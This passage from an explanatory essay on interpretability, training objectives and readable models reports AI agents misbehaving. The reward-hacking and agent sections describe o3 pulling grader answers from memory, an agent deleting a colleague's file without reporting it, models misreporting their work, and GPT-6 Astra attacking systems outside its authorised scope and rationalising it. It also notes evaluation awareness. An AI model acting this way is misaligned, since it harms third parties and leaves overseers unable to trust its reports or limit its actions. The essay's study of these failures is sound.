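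Of 15,840 settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. If n_c of N settings lead to statement c, the chance that two of them lead to different statements is

1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

which came to 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, many components", covered 41.1% of settings, and the next, "late layers, few components", covered 28.5%. An auditor with one set of defensible settings would file nearly the opposite of what another filed. Fixing the score, the most influential single choice, lowered the figure to 59.4%. When Mahale dropped the number of components from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about early, middle or late layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the real ones carry some information, though not a great deal.

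The 73.2% probably overstates how far careful researchers would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Another third had at least 5,000 edges and all led to the same statement. More than half the settings produced no circuit, and the losses were uneven, so one of the four scores accounts for half of the remaining settings. The study is a single-author preprint on one old model and one task. Mahale reports all these problems and has registered a replication on a second model, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. The 27.1% figure is more informative because it doesn't depend on the mix of circuit sizes in the same way.

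### Different circuits, one computation

Two circuits can look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model is given a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. They built versions of the task from rare, common and moderately common words, and ran ACDC three times on each version in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

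The 75 circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, circuits from the same kind of words had an average overlap of only 0.39, and circuits from different kinds 0.37. These differences in edges don't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. When the team added the edges that ACDC had found only with one kind of word to a common core, the gain in accuracy on other kinds of words was 81% to 97% of the gain on that kind. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets of words recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. When the team copied the model's internal state from a run on rare words into a run on common ones, the model gave the answer that belonged to the copied state.

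To check that the procedure could detect a difference where one existed, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the text at one signal, and answer from a memorised table at another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the procedure found circuits that overlapped little, and the parts it found for one rule did nothing for the other.

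This is good evidence that structural differences alone don't show different mechanisms. It seems to conflict with Mahale, who found that circuits in GPT-2 did not behave alike. Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.015. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of cases by chance. More of it probably comes from how the circuits were selected, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method with thresholds chosen to keep the circuits faithful, whereas Mahale included every combination of settings that returned anything.

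A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one variant of a task can perform poorly on another, and that the circuits for different variants can share few edges. Low overlap may mean a poor circuit, a redundant network or a real difference in mechanism. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations only by running each circuit on the other's examples.

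The company Goodfire had shown that a 32-billion-parameter model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but with "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Yavuz looked for alternatives within a single explanation by testing how many neurons in such a group are necessary. The test used 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?").

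The model then began its response with the first step's answer, here "Simba", in 26 of 32 cases. Twelve randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that made a model prefer "Simba" had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common each worked separately.

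Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer. Simple addition may explain much of this, because the effect of a subset in these groups was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons pushes the answer by one unit. If it takes four units to change the answer, any four neurons will do, and there are 495 such sets, many pairs of which have no neuron in common. If it takes seven, any two successful sets must share at least two neurons. So even when the neurons' effects are the same, whether an explanation looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to giving another answer. Yavuz chose the cut-off between sure and unsure after seeing some of the data, and calls the observation exploratory.

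### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation of a network need not be unique. Physicists can describe a pendulum with forces or with energies, and either description predicts its swing. Someone who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour could accept any explanation that lets them do so. Yavuz's 12 neurons pass a test of this kind, because they had nearly the same effect when the question was reworded. They had much less effect on other questions, so they are useful for one fact but not for multi-step reasoning in general.

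This defence works for someone who wants to produce a behaviour, but less well for someone who wants to prevent one. Suppose a developer finds a circuit that produces dangerous instructions and disables it. If a second circuit does the same thing, the network can still produce those instructions, and the explanation of the first circuit would not have revealed the second. Disabling the circuit may also damage unrelated abilities, as disabling larger components did in Li and Subramani's study. To prevent the behaviour, the developer needs to know every circuit that can produce it, or at least something that all of them depend on.

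An audit also needs more than one good explanation. If the rules allow a company to choose among hundreds of valid settings, it can file whichever explanation looks best, just as a researcher can pick the regression with the most convenient controls. Mahale suggests a rule that works without the regulator knowing which settings are right. The company would list every defensible setting, run them all, and file a statement only if a large enough share of them support it. In the GPT-2 study, no statement had the support of 80% of the settings. The company would still decide which settings are defensible, so a dispute like the one over the red-card controls could easily arise.

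Researchers could also make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues suggest borrowing more from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple model is a valid summary of a complicated one. An explanation would then have to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), however, one model either is or is not a causal abstraction of another, while real explanations can be partly right. A strict test might therefore leave a large network with no acceptable explanation instead of too many.

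Statisticians have long handled the same difficulty by reporting only what the data determine. The gardener who recorded time in both weeks and days can still say that the plant grows 1.6 cm a week, because every solution gives that rate. A comparable approach for circuits would be to run the discovery several times and keep the edges that most runs select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. Doing so raised the accuracy of their core circuits by about 5 percentage points. So far, this gives a stable core only for a particular method. On the same models, a gradient-based method they tried chose edges that overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60.

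## How are intended outputs specified when no one writes the function?

People who can't fully explain a trained network can still try to control what it learns by choosing what the training procedure optimises. To do this, they have to specify what they want in a form a computer can use.

In a statistical analysis, people state their intention partly by choosing the *estimand*, the precisely defined quantity they want to estimate. "The average height of dwarf seedlings in week 10, if watered daily" is an estimand, whereas "How tall do these seedlings get?" is too vague to be one. The formula then limits the answers the analysis can give. The loss is also part of the specification. Suppose three dwarf seedlings reach 5, 6 and 10 cm, and a gardener wants a single number as a forecast for the next one. Minimising the squared error gives the mean, 7 cm, while minimising the absolute error gives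 the median, 6 cm. Each is correct for a different estimand, so the gardener must state the estimand to know which to use.

Nobody can write an estimand for "a helpful answer". The designers of a chatbot instead express their intentions in several indirect ways:

| What designers supply | How it shapes the network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good outputs | Training makes similar outputs more likely | Which features of the examples matter |
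| A loss | Training avoids the errors that the loss penalises most | Behaviour on inputs unlike the examples |
| A reward | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely | Whether a high score means a good result |
| Written instructions | Graders apply them during training, or the network receives them with each request | How to interpret them and what to do when they conflict |

In *reinforcement learning*, the network attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. For a programming task, the score might be the share of automatic tests that the code passes. For a conversation, it might come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Both scores are *proxy objectives*, measurable quantities that designers optimise in place of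 what they want.

### A wrong objective or a wrong generalisation

Suppose the gardener trains a watering robot and rewards it for the plant's height as measured by a camera. The robot learns to push the camera closer to the plant, which makes the plant look taller. Here the objective is wrong because it gives a high score to behaviour the gardener doesn't want.

A network can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The network earned its reward by touching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the far right. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, because the network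 was still good at avoiding obstacles but pursued the wrong goal. It is a case of underspecification, since "go to the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level.

Designers can tell these failures apart by checking whether the training objective rewards the unwanted behaviour. Running past the coin earns no reward, so the reward is sound, and the remedy is to train on levels with the coin in other places. Pushing the camera earns a high reward, so training the robot on more plants would only reinforce that behaviour. The gardener has to change the reward or secure the camera so the robot can't move it.

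The distinction is less clear when the reward comes from a network trained on people's preferences. That network may score familiar answers correctly but unfamiliar ones badly. The chatbot's objective would then be wrong because the network generalised incorrectly. Collecting more preferences about unfamiliar answers might help, even though the chatbot did what its reward favoured.

### How a larger search makes a flawed score worse

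A small error in a score matters more when designers use the score to choose among many candidates. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus a measurement error, and the true value and the error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designer picks the candidate with the highest score.

The scores have variance 2, so if mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's average score is √2·mₙ. The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score. The score therefore overstates the winner's true value by an average of

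mₙ/√2.

With two candidates, m₂ is 0.56 and the overstatement is about 0.4. With 1,000 candidates, m₁₀₀₀ is 3.24 and the overstatement is about 2.3.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if errors are heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.03 |

When errors are normally distributed, a larger search makes the score more misleading but still finds better candidates. A designer who knows that value and error have equal variance can correct the score by halving it.

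A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. The last column of the table replaces the normal errors with draws from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. These errors exceed 6 about once in 200 draws, compared with about once in a billion for standard normal errors. A very high score s is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme true value, so the average true value of a candidate with that score is only about 4/s. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's true value rises at first, but by 1,000 candidates it is back to about where it was with two. With a million, choosing the highest score is hardly better than choosing at random. The t distribution's larger variance isn't the main cause, because normal errors with the same variance would leave the winner among 1,000 candidates with a true value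 of 1.6.

A loophole in a reward acts like a heavy tail, since a few behaviours earn very high scores for reasons unrelated to their value. The calculation can't predict how badly a particular network will turn out, because it assumes that candidates are independent of each other and that errors are independent of values. Gradient descent moves step by step towards whatever raises the score, including the errors, so the number of functions in a hypothesis space can't be used as n.

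Testing the winner again on new data removes the part of the overstatement that comes from random error, which is why held-out tests work. It doesn't remove errors that repeat, such as those from a camera that makes each plant look taller than it is.

### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking, such as ChatGPT's calculator hacking, exploits errors like these. METR, which tests AI systems, measured it in OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. On one set of research-engineering tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. In one case, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the grading code had already calculated. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR thinks the difference arose partly because o3 could see the full scoring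 code in the research tasks. A rate of reward hacking measured on one set of tasks therefore can't be assumed to hold on others.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, provides a wider comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios. An agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines rates from the tracker with some from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

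| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These models are all very large networks, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of almost 80. A large hypothesis space therefore doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable, and developers' choices seem to matter a great deal. The comparison can't show which choices matter, because the models' size, data and training all differ.

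Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the low rates more credible. But thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so the lowest rate in the table may not hold in real use.

User reports suggest that outright cheating is only a small part of the problem. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appeared in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2%, and reward hacking in 6.0%. Most incidents did little or no lasting harm, but 3.4% were rated severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave because the collection doesn't count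 tasks that went well. It probably also undercounts cheating, since users will notice a deleted folder sooner than a program written to pass its tests without working.

Cheating that developers overlook in training can have wider effects. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Gray Swan results, mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. A flaw in the objective had caused the models to generalise badly, much as narrowly harmful examples made the models that Soligo and colleagues studied broadly malicious.

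### A simple model with the wrong target

Simple models have some protection against reward hacking because a small hypothesis space contains fewer functions that exploit a flawed score. A straight-line model, for example, can't learn to push a camera to raise its score. But a small hypothesis space offers no protection when the target is wrong from the start.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital in the study automatically considered for the programme any patient whose score was in the top 3%.

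Cost is a plausible proxy for need because sick people generally need more treatment. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, so nobody could have found the problem by looking for race in its formula. It also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own target would not have revealed the bias. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic conditions each patient had.

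Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. To estimate what the share would be without the bias, the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation, so a hospital that only changed the algorithm's target would not necessarily get the same result.

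The researchers also trained new predictors on the same kinds of patient data, changing only the quantity to predict and not the complexity of the model. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The original algorithm would have ranked Black patients too low even if it had forecast costs perfectly, whether it used a regression, a points system or a neural network. A better forecast might have made the bias harder to notice, since hospitals would have had more reason to trust the scores.

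### Putting intentions in writing

Developers of language models now also describe what they want in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a *model specification*, a long document of principles, rules and examples, and Anthropic has a similar document called a constitution. People or other models use these documents to score answers during training, and the scores affect the network's weights. Developers can also include instructions in the text the network receives with each request.

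Written rules can cover things that no formula could, such as when to give medical information, but they can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. If the gardener's model must never predict a height above 12 cm but must also predict 1.6 cm of growth every week, arithmetic shows that it will eventually break one of the rules. No such calculation exists for "assume best intentions" and "avoid causing harm", so people notice the conflict only when somebody thinks of a request that triggers it.

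Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for such requests automatically. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as diplomatic cooperation or national sovereignty. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. They also made versions in which the user clearly favours one value. In one example, a user about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after filtering, including about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct.

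Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 to 6. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the ratings across models, using the value with the larger standard deviation. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in more than 70,000.

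Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement indicated problems in the specification. They used five OpenAI models, because OpenAI had published the only detailed specification at the time. They gave three language models the whole document and used them to classify each answer's compliance with it. An answer counted as a problem if the majority classified it as non-compliant or ambiguous.

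| Scenarios | At least one of the five models flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The cases in which the judges flagged all five models are the most informative, because if five models answer very differently and every answer breaks a rule, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. The judges flagged all five 4.6 times as often where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. Across finer bands of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% in the lowest to 9.7% in the highest, a factor of more than 13. The claim that disagreement goes with 5 to 13 times as many violations is based on these results, which cover one company's models and one document, not all twelve models.

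Some of the specification's rules conflict. When an answer could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm, a model that gives it risks breaking the safety rules, and one that refuses fails to assume best intentions. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the rules about factual accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues think it breaks a rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. The specification even tells models to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. It also has gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon, every model refused, and the judges passed every response. Some responses suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing, but the specification gave no reason to prefer the more useful ones.

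The exact numbers are hard to trust because the judges often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers, while o3 flagged 35.5%. If a flag from any one judge had been enough, all five models would have failed in 49.4% of high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the judges interpreting the specification differently. For example, one judge thought a model was right to decline to rewrite a Holocaust survivor's account in slang and emojis, while another thought the specification allowed it.

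This ambiguity affects training as well as measurement, because when models grade answers against a document, their interpretation of it becomes the objective. A company could then have an objective that is precise, in that the grader always returns a score, without having settled what the document's words mean. *Formal specifications*, which state requirements in mathematics so that a program can check them, avoid the ambiguity but can express far less.

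Stating the priorities explicitly doesn't reliably help either. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked the values by each model's answers and compared this ranking with one based on the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they put a model's stated ranking into its instructions, its choices often matched the ranking less well than before. This happened consistently with the Claude models. Earlier research they cite found that such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

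Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers word the questions. When Mahajan and colleagues let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and excluded those answers, the correlation between the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Models gave such answers to at least 48% of the abstract comparisons. A fixed ranking may therefore be a poor way to state anyone's priorities, since whether privacy should outweigh honesty depends on whose secret it is and what happens if it gets out.

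### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent's instructions must cover which actions it may take as well as what it should produce. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes how OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October 2026, partly because it didn't stay within such limits. The model could finish difficult tasks with less human help than its predecessor, but it was also more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had and hadn't done. It proceeded without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in late September that the model hadn't met the company's standard.

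The model had improved on another fault, stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that training rewarded finished tasks more reliably than it penalised unauthorised steps, since a model that gives up and one that asks for permission both leave the task unfinished. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause when it announced the decision, so the cause could equally be how the model generalised from a sound objective.

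Two tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how hard it is to establish that a model will stay within its limits. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents that were meant to be completing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

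The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked a software supplier without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued even though its instructions prohibited anything not listed. Sometimes it acknowledged in its written reasoning that a step was outside the permitted scope, then justified the step as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A clearer instruction would probably have made little difference in those runs.

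The results may conflict because GPT-6 Astra had learned restraint only in situations like those in OpenAI's test, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation. Another possible explanation is that the institute counted completed attacks, so a more capable model could score worse without being more willing to attack. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

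OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI rated it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one reason OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after the security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access protects outside websites during training even if the models haven't learned to leave them alone, but customers want agents that can use the internet.

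## Can a flexible model keep a form that people can read and constrain?

Designers can rule out functions by restricting the hypothesis space, whereas rewards, examples and written instructions only influence what a network learns. As Liang points out, if the search covers only linear rules, or only rules that never fall as some input rises, the fitted rule will have that property whatever the data. Several designs allow many more functions than a linear model does and still keep part of the model readable or fixed.

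| Design | What the search chooses | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | The shape of one curve per variable | Every curve, as a plot |
| Sparse decision tree | A few yes-or-no questions and their order | The whole rule |
| Symbolic regression | The formula itself | The whole formula |
| Monotonicity constraint | Everything except the direction of some effects | Only that those directions are right |
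| Concept bottleneck | How to detect named concepts in the input | How the concepts produce the output |
| Weight-sparse network | Which few connections to keep | Small circuits, with effort |

### One curve per variable

A *generalised additive model* gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(expected outcome) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

The function g puts the outcome on a convenient scale. For a probability p, it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With this choice of g, the model is a logistic regression if all the curves are straight lines.

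Suppose the gardener has fitted such a model to records of which seedlings survived the winter, and b is 0.4. For one seedling, the gardener reads these values off the plotted curves:

| Variable | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 11 cm | +0.9 |
| Coldest night | −4 °C | −1.6 |
| Waterings per week | 2 | +0.5 |

The total is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. In a greenhouse where the coldest night is 3 °C, the temperature curve might give +0.3 instead of −1.6, which would raise the total to 2.1 and the chance to 89%. Moving a seedling to the greenhouse adds 1.9 to the total however tall the seedling is, so the gardener can check the temperature curve without considering the other curves.

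An *explainable boosting machine* builds these curves out of many tiny decision trees. The program cycles through the variables. For each one, it fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors, using only that variable, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model. After thousands of rounds, the trees for temperature add up to one step-shaped curve, which can take almost any shape and still be drawn on a single plot.

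Adding up a separate curve for each variable can't represent cases where one variable's effect depends on another. The plants in the earlier example grew 2 + 2s + w + 6sw centimetres, where s stands for sun and w for water. The best additive model is 0.5 + 5s + 4w, which is wrong by 1.5 cm for every combination of sun and water. Explainable boosting machines can therefore add terms for selected pairs of variables, each of which people can read as a coloured grid. One such term fits these plants exactly. But 23 variables form 253 pairs, so the program has to pick only a few to keep the model readable.

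Readable curves can expose misleading patterns in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to the risk of dying from pneumonia and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. The hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. Because asthma has its own term, a doctor can spot the error and remove it by hand. The most accurate network for this problem might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

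### Short trees and searched formulas

A decision tree is easy to read if it has few leaves, the end points where it gives an answer. Programs usually grow a tree greedily, adding at each step the question that helps most right away. Suppose seedlings thrive only if the gardener either waters or shades them, but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Asking about either water or shade alone leaves two groups that are each half healthy, so neither question helps by itself and the greedy method may stop.

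An *optimal sparse tree* minimises a score for the whole tree at once:

error rate + λ × number of leaves.

With λ at 0.01, a tree with no splits scores 0.51, a tree that splits only on water scores 0.52, and a tree with four leaves that splits on both scores 0.04. The program searches over complete trees and discards a family of them whenever it can prove that none will beat the best tree found so far. If the search finishes, it proves that no tree has a lower score on the training data, though others may tie. The proof doesn't cover new cases.

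*Symbolic regression* searches over formulas. The program combines variables, numbers and operations such as multiplication and logarithms into many candidate expressions, and keeps those that best combine accuracy and brevity. For the four seedling heights, such a search would discard the most useful formula, the S-shaped curve that levels off at 12 cm, because the straight line is shorter and has a lower mean squared error (0.05 versus 0.15). To prevent this, the gardener would have to give the program information about the dwarf variety.

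### Ruling out functions by their shape

One way to supply such knowledge is a *monotonicity constraint*, which requires the output never to fall, or never to rise, as a particular input increases and the others stay the same. Take the family of curves that passes through all four seedling points for any value of c:

1 + 2x − x(x − 1)/2 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/3 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

With c at −0.04, the forecast for week 10 was a plausible-looking 14.4 cm. But that curve climbs to about 34 cm in week 8 and then shrinks by 20 cm in two weeks. Plants don't do that, so the gardener can require that height never fall between week 0 and week 10. The slope of the curve is

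19/6 − 3x + x² + c(4x³ − 18x² + 22x − 6).

At week 10 the slope equals 73.2 + 2,414c, which is negative if c is below −0.030. At week 0 it equals 19/6 − 6c, which is negative if c is above 0.528. Between those limits the slope is never negative during the ten weeks. The constraint therefore removes every curve with c outside that range, including the one that predicted −624 cm.

The remaining forecasts range from 63 cm to almost 29 metres, so the constraint has removed absurd functions without identifying a good one. If the gardener also requires heights of at most 12 cm, no curve in the family remains, which shows that the family is wrong for a dwarf plant.

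In a linear model, a monotonicity constraint just fixes the sign of a coefficient. Boosted-tree programs enforce it by rejecting any split that would reverse the required direction and by limiting the values allowed below each split they keep. The model may contain hundreds of trees that nobody can read, but its predictions are guaranteed to follow the required direction for every input.

### A cancer model built to doctors' expectations

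Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) applied such constraints to a model that predicts whether men treated for prostate cancer will live another ten years, in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. Their data covered 85,432 American patients diagnosed in 2004 and 2005, with 23 variables for each. They used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. Without constraints, the predicted chance of survival sometimes rose as the tumour stage got worse. A neural network's predictions had a similar error, though the curve had a different shape.

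The team asked five clinicians how an increase in each variable would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. It looked for variables on which most of the clinicians agreed and discussed these with its main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine variables that should never raise the chance of survival as they increase, including age, other illnesses, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood.

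The constraints did not reduce accuracy. The team measured accuracy by *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models with and without constraints both scored 0.77 when trained on about 68,000 patients. The team then repeated the comparison on 300 random samples at each of 18 smaller sizes. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients, where the data alone provide little information, and equally well with more.

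Vallon and colleagues also reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or tumour stage. These models did significantly worse at every sample size. This suggests that the original constraints didn't harm performance because they were roughly correct, so a designer can't assume that every plausible-sounding rule will be harmless.

Clinicians did not clearly prefer the constrained model. Six clinicians each compared the two models on 36 patients, using SHAP charts of the five variables that contributed most to each prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with guessing. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031), and Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could help train such models. The evidence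 is weak because only one clinician reviewed each patient and the models were trained on just 400 patients. The charts may also be poorly suited to this comparison, because a monotonicity violation concerns how a prediction changes when a value changes, and a chart of one patient doesn't show that.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The cancer model kept its accuracy but remained unreadable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who develops readable models, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that designers can often have both accuracy and readability. When data consist of meaningful, well-prepared variables, she says, complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones. One of her examples is a rule for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two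 years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. For such decisions, she thinks a readable model is also safer than an unreadable one explained afterwards, because the explanation may not match what the model does.

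Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) give a reason why accurate simple models should be common in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. A simple model probably exists among those almost as accurate as the best, called the Rashomon set, if that set is large. Suppose one function in 1,000 belongs to the set, and 5,000 readable trees are spread at random through the hypothesis space. The chance that at least one of the trees belongs to the set is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only one function in a million belongs to it, the chance is 0.5%.

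Real trees aren't scattered at random, and all of them could lie far from any good function. Semenova and colleagues' mathematical results therefore require the simple functions to approximate the larger space well. Developers usually can't measure the Rashomon set of a large hypothesis space. But in the group's experiments, very different algorithms tended to perform alike when the set was large, so a developer can try several algorithms and treat similar performance as a hint that a simple model will do. Later work by the same group suggests that noisy outcomes enlarge the set. Many important outcomes in medicine and criminal justice are noisy in this sense, because the recorded variables leave much of their variation unexplained.

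Liang describes a way to measure what simplicity costs on a given data set. The *completeness* of a model is

(error of a naive model − error of the model) / (error of the naive model − lowest achievable error).

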